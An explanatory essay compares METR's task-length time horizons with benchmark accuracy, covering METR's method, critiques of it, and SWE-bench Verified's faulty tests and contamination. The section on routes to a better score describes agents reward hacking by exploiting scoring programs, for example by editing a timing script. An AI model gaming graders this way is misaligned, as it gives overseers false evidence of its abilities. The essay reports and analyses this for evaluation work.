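# Task length and benchmark accuracy as measures of AI capability

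## What the two measures count, and what is claimed for task length

Researchers usually measure what an AI system can do by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, and reporting the system's accuracy, the percentage of problems it solves. Two well-known benchmarks are SWE-bench, whose problems come from real software projects, and ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that people find easy. Since 2025 many researchers have preferred to measure the length of task a system can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need to do the same work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities of AI models, introduced this measure in March 2025 with a chart that has since drawn a lot of attention and a fair amount of criticism.

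### What a score of 70% leaves open

Suppose a model solves 70 of the 100 problems in a benchmark, for an accuracy score of 70%. That score alone doesn't show whether a typical problem would take a schoolchild ten seconds or an engineer a week. It also depends on the test as much as on the model. If the designer drops the 40 easiest problems, all of which the model had solved, the same model solves 30 of the remaining 60 and scores 50%. Accuracy scores work well enough for ranking models on the same test, but scores from different tests have no common unit.

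This matters more because benchmarks stop being useful over time. David Rein, a METR researcher who previously worked on GPQA, a benchmark of very difficult science questions, describes the usual pattern in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Models do badly on a new benchmark, developers improve them, and scores climb until they reach 100% or a somewhat lower "noise ceiling" caused by errors in the test. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning that the best systems solve nearly all of it and it no longer separates them. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes the same thing as a loss of headroom and discriminative power.

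The usual remedy is a harder test. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, which has questions from many academic subjects. After models had mastered it, its lead author helped to write Humanity's Last Exam. Everyone agrees that the second test is harder, but it is hard to tell by how much, so nobody can compare the scores of a model from 2020 and a model from 2026. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* observes that each replacement also costs more, because the tasks that still challenge the best models are more elaborate.

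Many of the newer tests require a piece of work instead of an answer. They test an agent, an AI model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. A language model by itself only produces text. It needs a harness (some authors write "scaffold"), the software that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs it in a loop. In The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an edited transcript of a podcast with Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Rein, Barnes recalls that before this software existed she in effect did its job by hand, copying code from an early GPT-3 model into a terminal. An agent's score always measures the model and harness together, whether the score is for task length or accuracy.

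### Task length, and why it is not running time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, turned a 2023 proposal by Richard Ngo into a numerical measure, the 50% time horizon. They estimate the task length, measured by the time skilled people need, at which a model succeeds half the time. To do this, they time people on a set of tasks, run agents on the same tasks, and fit a curve of success against task length. The tasks range from identifying which of four files is a shell script (three seconds) to speeding up a tool for testing financial trades with custom code for a graphics processor (eight hours). The 80% time horizon is the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

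A model that succeeds "half the time" at a given task length mostly succeeds consistently on some tasks and fails consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation keeps its current estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, which always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third, and was unreliable on the rest. Task length is based on how long a person would take, and METR advises readers to imagine that person as a new hire or freelancer who knows the trade but has never seen the project.

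The name "time horizon" can also be misread as running time, which is how long an agent works without a human stepping in. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR about misreadings of his own paper, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace at a 50% success rate. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are therefore a person's working time, not the model's. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, or run all night on a task that would take a person an hour and still get it wrong.

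METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one thousand-hour task, because many people (or many copies of a model) could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### Three claims for task length

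People who prefer task length to accuracy make three claims for it and often conflate them, though any one could be false even if the others were true.

The inventors of task length argue most strongly that it stays comparable over many years. Kwa and colleagues say that ordinary benchmarks cannot meaningfully compare models as far apart as GPT-2, from 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. Testers asked GPT-2 to supply the last word of a passage, as Rein recalls in The Transcript Desk's transcript, and asked later models to write short programs. The time humans need for each task measures the difference in difficulty in seconds and minutes. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an explanation for lay readers, stresses that any task can be placed on this scale. Testers can therefore put problems from unrelated benchmarks on one axis, and can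 add longer tasks as models improve without redefining the unit. The scale has no ceiling at 100%, though models can still reach the point where they complete every task in a particular set.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) offers a rival way to link tests that do not overlap, by combining many benchmarks into a single score per model. *Agent Island* (2026) mentions it as a response to saturation. ECI points have no meaning outside the index, whereas anyone can understand an hour of work. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* therefore counts time horizons among the "natural" metrics, those that directly estimate a real-world quantity.

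One doubt is whether difficulty comes down to time. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a sceptical essay, describes METR's hope as an "omnibenchmark" for roughly any model on roughly any task. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein for AXRP, offered a counterexample. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation for someone who knows how, yet the equation seems harder in a way that time doesn't measure. Rein replied that METR wants to leave that kind of difficulty out. Existing benchmarks already measure expertise, and models do superbly on them while still fumbling errands of several steps. He hopes that length, with expertise factored out, comes closer to measuring something like agency. The reply seems fair, but it narrows the claim, since a horizon would then measure how far a model can carry a piece of work rather than difficulty in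 general.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) restates the doubt as a condition that researchers can check. Two models can be compared only if human time predicts AI success across the whole range between their horizons. If the relation between human time and difficulty for AI changes within that range, a doubling low on the chart may not be the same gain in capability as a doubling high on the chart.

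Barnes comes closest to stating the second claim, that task length is harder to game. In the conversation that The Transcript Desk transcribed, she argues that people tend to overfit to narrow benchmarks built around one supposedly missing skill. METR prefers long, difficult tasks that resemble real work. If testers keep those tasks out of the training data and make them diverse enough, a model that completes them from end to end must have the underlying abilities. This makes sense, because a model can get a quarter of the marks on a four-option exam by guessing, but it can't guess its way through a day's engineering to a working program.

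She adds that the makers of tests like ARC-AGI look for tasks that are cheap to produce and that current models fail. She argues that such tasks are outliers, so scores on them are likely to rise sharply later, partly by regression to the mean and partly because AI companies produce synthetic training data aimed at the test. METR tried to avoid choosing tasks because current models failed them. It may not have fully succeeded, since Kwa concedes in his piece for METR that he and his colleagues, like other benchmark developers, mostly make tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in a year or two.

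Barnes's argument concerns the tasks and has little to do with the unit used to report results. Long, varied, secret problems would be just as hard to game if METR simply reported the percentage solved. Even at its strongest, then, the argument supports a way of building tests that happened to be introduced alongside a new way of reporting results.

The third claim is that task length tracks economic value better than accuracy does. Employers buy labour by the hour, so a measure in hours of skilled work is close to what they pay for. *BRIDGE* (2026) makes a milder version of the point by treating human completion time as a link between benchmarks and real-world applications. Barnes's test is whether a firm could contract the work out to a model, or use the model in place of an employee in the first week on the job. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the shortest tasks that could stand alone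 as economically relevant projects take around one hour, much longer than the items in a benchmark of quick questions.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) adds an argument from compounding. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ, which falls to one half at *n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*). At *p* = 99% that is about 69 steps; at 99.9% it is about 693. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, which looks like stagnation, even though the model could complete tasks ten times as long with the same 50% chance of success. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, and Barnes doubts that a constant risk per step fits the data perfectly, so one shouldn't rely on the exact multiple. The paper concludes that further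 spending on computing power may be worth the cost if the length of tasks a model can complete indicates its economic value.

The claim depends mostly on that "if". Kwa warns in the same piece for METR that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean that people can hand over every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation either. The claim worth testing is therefore that longer horizons go with more valuable work, though not necessarily in proportion, and do so more dependably than higher accuracy scores.

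### Four routes to a better score

Gaming means raising a score, on purpose or not, without a matching rise in the ability it is meant to measure. Accuracy scores and time horizons can both, in principle, be gamed in four ways. The nine cases that follow test the three claims against these four ways.

The most familiar problem is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. The model may then succeed by remembering the answer, as *Agent Island* warns, and paraphrasing or translating the questions is not enough to prevent this. METR's main protection is to keep most of its tasks secret. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), only about 15% of its task suite, the set of tasks from which it estimates horizons, is public. METR also tries to avoid tasks that a model could complete by copying from a web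 tutorial. For example, one task is to train a small language model without using division or exponentiation, which rules out the standard method.

Keeping test problems secret does much less to guard against training on the same kind of task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* treats this as distinct from contamination. The model practises on many similar problems, none of them leaked from the test, and really does get better at them, but it is a mistake to take the higher score as a sign of general ability. Kwa points out that any task a program can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries repeatedly and gets a reward when its result passes the check. To avoid overestimating what models do in real work, testers would have to build more realistic exercises than the AI companies build for themselves, which he calls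 hard. Rein grants, in The Transcript Desk's transcript, that training data already resembles METR's suite more than either resembles a random sample of economically relevant tasks.

An agent can also cheat during the test by exploiting the scorer, a form of what researchers call reward hacking. For example, if a task asks for a faster program and a script times the result, an agent with a command line might edit the script and leave the program alone. A long task on a live computer gives an agent many ways to do this and a multiple-choice exam almost none, so the kind of test that Barnes recommends may be more vulnerable to this form of cheating. METR searches its runs for such behaviour with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several human reviewers then decide which runs to re-score. Rein says that METR has worked to harden its scoring programs but still sees agents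 exploit them, perhaps increasingly.

The last route is a favourable choice of harness or settings. A tester can tune the harness to one benchmark, allow more attempts, or raise the budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. When someone announces an impressive result, Barnes first asks how much work went into fitting the harness to those tasks, because a narrow fit can raise scores on them a great deal and usually lowers scores on others. Small choices also affect the score. Rein reports that agents often submit their work far too early unless the harness tells them how much of their budget they have used. METR makes its own adjustments on a small development set and then measures on a separate, larger set of tasks, which limits how much the tuning can inflate the result.

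Test settings can also understate a model's ability if the budget is too small. Rein describes spending hundreds or even low thousands of dollars on computing before METR is confident that a new model cannot do a task. Two careful testers could therefore publish different horizons for the same model because their budgets differed.

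## METR's 2025 study and how it computes a time horizon

METR first computed time horizons for about a dozen models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every horizon depends on how long people took to do the tasks, so most arguments about METR's chart are about the tasks and the timing rather than the curve fitting.

### The tasks and the people who timed them

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The full HCAST collection has 189 tasks, according to *Think Fast* (2026), so the study used about half. One HCAST task, which takes people nine minutes, is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Another, which takes 56 minutes, is to infer from examples how to convert data from one format to another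 and write a script to do it.

Seven tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that each take a person about eight hours. In one of these, the goal is to restore as much of a damaged language model's old performance as possible.

METR wrote the other 66 tasks for the study because it needed much shorter tasks to measure the early models. Even the easiest HCAST tasks take about a minute, and GPT-3 failed all of them. The new tasks, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are single steps that take between one and 30 seconds. For example, one task is to pick which of four files most likely contains a password, given only their names. The staff who wrote the questions hadn't seen any model's answers, so they couldn't choose questions based on how hard they were for AI.

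To time the HCAST tasks, METR hired contractors who worked in the same computer environment as the agents. It recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for success and for beating other people's times. The whole study used more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The HCAST times come from 286 successful attempts. METR also estimated the times of 21 tasks itself, using informal test runs and the times of similar tasks. METR employees timed the very short questions with a web app, because the normal setup adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead. All RE-Bench tasks count as eight hours, since METR had given people that long to get the best score they could.

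When several people completed a task, METR took the geometric mean of their times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average is 75. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts AI success better because it gives less weight to occasional very slow attempts. In a 2026 piece for METR, Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would have made the times about 25% longer.

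METR left out the failed attempts. This biases the times downwards, because someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task would take them longer than that. METR excluded these attempts because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI model. Some lacked the expertise for the task or got bored, and the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early and switch to a task where they expected to earn more. The bias is probably worst for the long tasks, many of which people failed more than half the time.

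METR also applied its method to the contractors, as if they were a model, and found a 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though it would pay them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers this figure artificially low, for the same reasons. Still, it gives grounds to doubt that a person reliably completes every task on the list in the time given for it.

### From passes and fails to a horizon

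Each model attempted each task around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. (METR now uses six runs.) A program grades every attempt. Some programs return a pass or fail, and others return a score, which METR converts to a pass or fail using a threshold. For RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on a task.

When Kwa and colleagues kept the partial scores instead of converting them to pass or fail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon rose from around 50 minutes to nearly two hours, because it is easier to get half marks on average than to match a person half the time.

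METR then has, for each model, a list of tasks with a human time and several passes or fails for each. It fits a logistic curve to the list, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for yes-or-no outcomes:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

- *t* is the time that people need for the task.
- *p* is the estimated probability that the model completes it.
- *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as *t*.
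- *β* (beta) is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.
- ln is the natural logarithm. It makes a step from one minute to two count as much as a step from one hour to two.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

METR knows *t* and the results, and it fits *h* and *β* to match those results as closely as possible. If a task's length equals the model's horizon, the two logarithms cancel, and the predicted probability of success is σ(0), or one half. METR weights each task in a family of *n* similar tasks by 1/√*n* so that large families don't dominate the fit.

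The formula comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate both the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same answers. The standard version has a separate slope for each question, but METR gives each model a slope instead. More importantly, METR sets the difficulty of a task equal to the logarithm of the human time, rather than estimating it from how models do on the task, so the time horizon comes out in minutes.

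The formula is easier to use when rearranged into odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

For example, METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (289/27)^β = 4 and β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.58. The two horizons determine the rest of the curve. On one-hour tasks, the curve gives odds of (289/60)^0.58, or about 2.5 to 1, which is a success rate of about 71%. On eight-hour tasks, which take a person a full working day, the odds are (289/480)^0.58, or about 0.74 to 1, which is a success rate of about 43%. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds by a third.

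This curve is flatter than usual. The average slope for the original tasks is about 0.87 in the natural logarithms used here. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives it as roughly 0.6 because METR fits its curves with logarithms to base 2. A model with that average slope and the same 289-minute horizon would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about a fifth of its 50% horizon, the ratio that Kwa and colleagues reported for the models in their paper. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio was less than a tenth. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ considerably in how reliably they complete short tasks.

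The 80% horizon is also only partly a separate measurement, because the curve has just two parameters. Kwa points out that a model can get better at the long tasks it usually fails and end up with a lower 80% horizon, since the extra successes flatten the whole curve. METR's data can't be used to measure horizons at higher success rates. The formula would give Claude Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which reflects the shape of the curve more than anything METR observed. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

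METR still observes only whether each attempt passed. The table shows both the average success rates that Kwa and colleagues report and the horizons that METR estimated with the original tasks.

| Model | HCAST | RE-Bench | SWAA | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 23% | 0% | 98% | 5.4 min |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 98% | 9.2 min |
| o1 | 54% | 7% | 100% | 39 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 4% | 100% | 56 min |
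| o3 | 65% | 40% | – | 94 min |

Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy on HCAST rose from 23% to 58% while the time horizon grew tenfold, though both measures are based on much the same runs. The horizon grew so much more because METR places the successes on a scale of human completion times that runs from seconds to many hours. METR can also estimate a horizon from only a benchmark's overall accuracy and the human completion times for its tasks. It assumes the average slope and finds the horizon at which the formula predicts that accuracy, but warns of large errors when the horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length.

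Anything that produces undeserved passes, such as a leaked solution or an exploited scoring program, therefore raises the horizon along with the accuracy score. The human times add information about the tasks, but not about whether a pass was earned.

### A doubling about every seven months

METR plotted the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitted a straight line, which on such a chart means exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days) from 2019 to 2025, which is more than a tripling each year. The line fitted very well (R² was at least 0.96), while linear growth in minutes fitted poorly. The 80% horizons doubled at a similar pace. With only the models from 2023 onwards and without the very short tasks, the doubling time was 172 days, a difference that Kwa and colleagues consider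 within the margin of error.

METR extended the trend line to estimate when the time horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, and got an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The interval assumes that the trend continues, and the paper's forecast about real software work also assumes that the results on METR's tasks carry over to that work. The summary at the top of the announcement, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), omits the second assumption and predicts that in under five years agents will independently complete "a large fraction of software tasks that currently take humans days or weeks".

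An error in a single horizon matters much less to such a forecast than an error in the slope. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving all the horizons would delay the one-month mark by 0.6 years, because AI would need one more doubling to get there. If the doubling time were twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years. Kwa therefore regards the long-run slope as the main result and does not worry much about the individual values. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

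In January 2026 METR revised the task suite and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15, which brought the total to 228. It also updated 53 tasks and gave about half of them a new human completion time. Most of the removed or updated tasks had confusing instructions, errors in their scoring programs, or loopholes that an agent could exploit. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

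The new suite changed some horizons considerably. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, the trend since 2023 became steeper, and its doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR carried over the old values for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which would mean it is now measuring a slightly different quantity.

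METR switched to new testing software at the same time, and checked the effect by running five models on the original tasks with both the old and new software. With the new software, the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, and that of o3 fell from 94 to 78. Only o3 and GPT-4o differed by more than chance would explain, and both did better with the old software. The increase of about a third for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore be mostly noise.

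### Three checks on realism

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. A program can grade them, the agent works alone, a single mistake rarely makes it fail, and the environment doesn't change while it is thinking. Kwa and colleagues listed these differences and tried three ways of finding out whether they matter.

METR repeated the calculation on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench for which human annotators had estimated how long each problem would take. The time horizon also grew exponentially there, but much faster. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, it rose sixfold on METR's own tasks (from 6.4 minutes to 39) and more than sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified (from 0.83 minutes to 51).

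The likely explanation is that the annotators underestimated how long the easy problems take. METR timed contractors on four problems that the annotators had rated at under 15 minutes, and the contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The calculation had assumed 3.9 minutes for problems of this kind. Underestimating the easy problems makes weak models look weaker than they are, which makes the trend look steeper. The check supports exponential growth, but it also shows how much a doubling time depends on accurate human times. The models and the formula were the same, and poor estimates for the easy tasks were apparently enough to change the pace a great deal.

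As another check, METR's staff rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for "messiness", giving a point for each of 16 properties that make real work awkward, such as a changing environment, a limited resource or no way to check one's answer. Each point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict. But models improved just as fast on messier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier half and the tidier half.

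This is only slightly reassuring about the trend, because even the messier half of the suite is rather clean. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, while METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

METR's smallest and most realistic check used five recent issues from one of its own code repositories, work that its staff needed to do anyway. METR gave the issues to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and had outside contractors try some of them. The staff who maintained the code graded the solutions by hand, as they would a colleague's.

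The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers. One job was to add simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. The models failed it in all of about 30 runs. Since o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, that result would be surprising for a five-minute task but is roughly what one would expect for a 93-minute task. In general, the models' results fitted the contractors' times but not the maintainers'.

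If that ratio held elsewhere, an hour on METR's scale would correspond to between 3 and 12 minutes of work by someone who knows the code. In *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, the blogger tuesdaybornwhale concludes that METR is measuring the wrong thing, because most programmers work on code they know well, and judging whether AI can automate their work requires comparing it with them. METR accepts that people who know the code work faster, which is why it tells readers to picture a new hire. But five issues are far too few to establish a conversion rate, and the gap should be smaller on HCAST tasks, which METR designed to need little background knowledge.

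### Are the human times good enough?

Nathan Witkin criticizes METR's timing of human attempts in *Against the METR graph*. He divides the 286 successful attempts by the 97 HCAST tasks and gets about three people per task. METR found these people mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, which he thinks gave them a reason to work slowly, though it also paid bonuses for quick success. He argues that such a small, biased sample can't represent software engineers in general, and that if the times are wrong, the graph's whole vertical axis is wrong too.

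METR's Kwa concedes that the timed attempts are few and that top engineers would be faster, but says this hardly affects the trend. When METR multiplied every task's time by a random factor as large as the differences it had seen between people's times, the results barely changed.

This makes up for the small number of people, because random errors cancel out, but it doesn't remove a shared bias. A bias that lengthened all the times by the same factor would raise every horizon by that factor without changing the doubling time. An error that grows with task length is more of a problem, because it would distort the doubling time. Kwa responds that the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or a little over 13 doublings. If the longest times were overestimated by a factor of two relative to the shortest, one of those doublings would be spurious, and the long-run doubling time would be off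 by only about 8%.

The same error would distort the measured trend more over a shorter period. According to Kwa, his colleague Tom Cunningham noted that METR never timed anyone on most of the longer tasks. If METR systematically misjudged how long those tasks take, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

It's also unclear whether the times are too long or too short overall. Hourly pay and unfamiliar tasks bias them upward, while leaving out the failures biases them downward.

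Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic, and he cites METR's own messiness ratings as evidence. No model in the study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and he thinks that result should have been the headline. He is right that it would have given a much more sober picture of what the models of early 2025 could do. METR's best answer is that models improved at the same rate on both halves, but this doesn't address his point about how low the success rates were.

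His remaining objection is contamination. He reports that about 34% of the full HCAST collection has public solutions, and that around a third of the task families he could identify in METR's study belong to that group. This doesn't contradict METR's statement that it keeps most tasks secret, because a private task can still have a solution on the web. Newer models may well have seen more of these solutions than older ones, in which case contamination would steepen the trend as well as raise the time horizons. The repository issues offer a little evidence against a large effect, since they were new to the models and the results on them still roughly fitted the curve.

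In a reply to readers on Transformer, which published an edited version of his essay, Witkin maintains that the chart should not change anyone's views at all. He grants that it is decent evidence that AI is getting better at software engineering, but says everyone already knew this. I think his dismissal of the chart goes too far. On the original tasks, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a factor of more than 50 in under three years. Revising the task suite and switching between kinds of average changed individual horizons by a factor of about two or less. The evidence for fast growth on tasks of this kind is therefore fairly strong, although it doesn't show whether the doubling time since 2023 is closer to four months or six.

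### Is a longer task a harder one?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, make a more basic objection in *The latest AI scaling graph*. They praise the care that went into the tasks and most of the technical paper, but argue that the idea behind the chart is wrong because the time a task takes doesn't measure its difficulty. The time needed to count the words in a passage, for example, depends almost entirely on the passage's length. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade, so songwriting has no clear place on the chart. They suspect that one could build two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one averaging 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes, and find that GPT-4 gets half of each right. Its four-minute horizon would then be arbitrary.

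Songwriting is the weaker example, since METR only uses tasks with clear criteria for success. The argument about two sets of tasks is better, and METR's data give it some support. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, and made it messier by giving the files meaningless names and saying less about where to look. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that phrase, found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed.

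Other results support the same conclusion. Kwa and colleagues measured how much better or worse each model did on a task than the task's length would predict, and these deviations had a correlation of 0.38 between models. Models therefore tend to do unexpectedly badly on the same tasks, so something besides length makes tasks difficult for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. The price should be a fair guide to the hours of work, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why it wasn't.

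Kwa and colleagues at METR reply that a time horizon always depends on the domain, the set of tasks, and the skill and background knowledge of the people timed on them. They expect different values in law or mathematics. Marcus and Davis grant that the paper was careful about this. On this point, they criticize METR's blog and social media posts, and people who took a chart of software tasks as a forecast for all mental work.

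The 2026 revision is a rough test of Marcus and Davis's argument, because METR changed the set of tasks and measured some of the same models again. GPT-4's horizon did depend on the choice of tasks. For the later of the two versions that METR retested, it fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. That is a factor of about two, while the two sets that Marcus and Davis imagine differ by a factor of 40. The test was mild, though, since METR drew the new tasks from the same collection. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) acknowledges that some tasks, such as simple spatial reasoning, are quick for people and hard for AI, and that others are the reverse. It still takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real.

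The most careful test of the unit so far is *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by two statisticians at Berkeley, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, they estimated how difficult each task was for AI and compared this with how long it takes humans. They let the data determine the shape of the relation, whereas METR's formula assumes a straight line. Overall, human time was a good guide to difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, however, the relation was nearly flat, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Outside that range, it was close to the straight line METR assumes. Their curve was also better than METR's at predicting results that they had held back from the fitting.

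One possible cause is how people spend their time on short tasks. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This time adds to a task's length without making it harder for a model.

Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's original estimates, the leading models from GPT-4 in early 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024 all had horizons in the flat range, so their doublings probably represent less progress than they appear to on the chart. The doublings since then are more comparable with one another. Horizons are only comparable over many years if a doubling means the same thing throughout,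 and Nguyen and Fithian show that it hasn't, though they don't dispute that horizons grew exponentially.

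## SWE-bench and ARC-AGI as accuracy scores under pressure

Supporters of task length often contrast it with scores on SWE-bench and ARC-AGI. Within about two years, the best models went from failing most problems on both benchmarks to solving nearly all of them. Some of that rise came from better models and some from leaked answers, faulty tests or a change of harness. Most of these faults can distort a time horizon too.

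### How SWE-bench Verified lost its use

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is based on a bug report or feature request and the change a programmer wrote to resolve it. The model gets the report or request and the code as it stood before that change, and has to write its own change. A program then runs one set of tests that failed on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and another set that passed before and should still pass, to check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model never sees the tests, and its change must pass all of them.

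Many of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair or ambiguous. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard figure in announcements of new models. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

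In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair fails unless the model happens to choose that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description left out. One problem came from a change that fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

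OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 138 problems it audited, or 59.4%. Those 82 make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, and some of the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit may also have faults. Even 16% is higher than the 5–10% that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had estimated earlier. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced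 the new code and its line numbers from a problem's ID alone.

OpenAI published examples of this but no count, so it's unclear how many points contamination added, though a later score allows a rough estimate. If the 82 faulty problems were impossible to solve, no model could score above 83.6%. But in kmdupree's Hacker News thread *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, a commenter who said he had co-created SWE-bench put the best score at 93.9%. A model with that score must have passed at least about 50 of the 82. Some of these may have been very hard rather than impossible, and a model can sometimes guess a missing name, but 50 is a lot to get right that way, so memory probably accounts for some of them.

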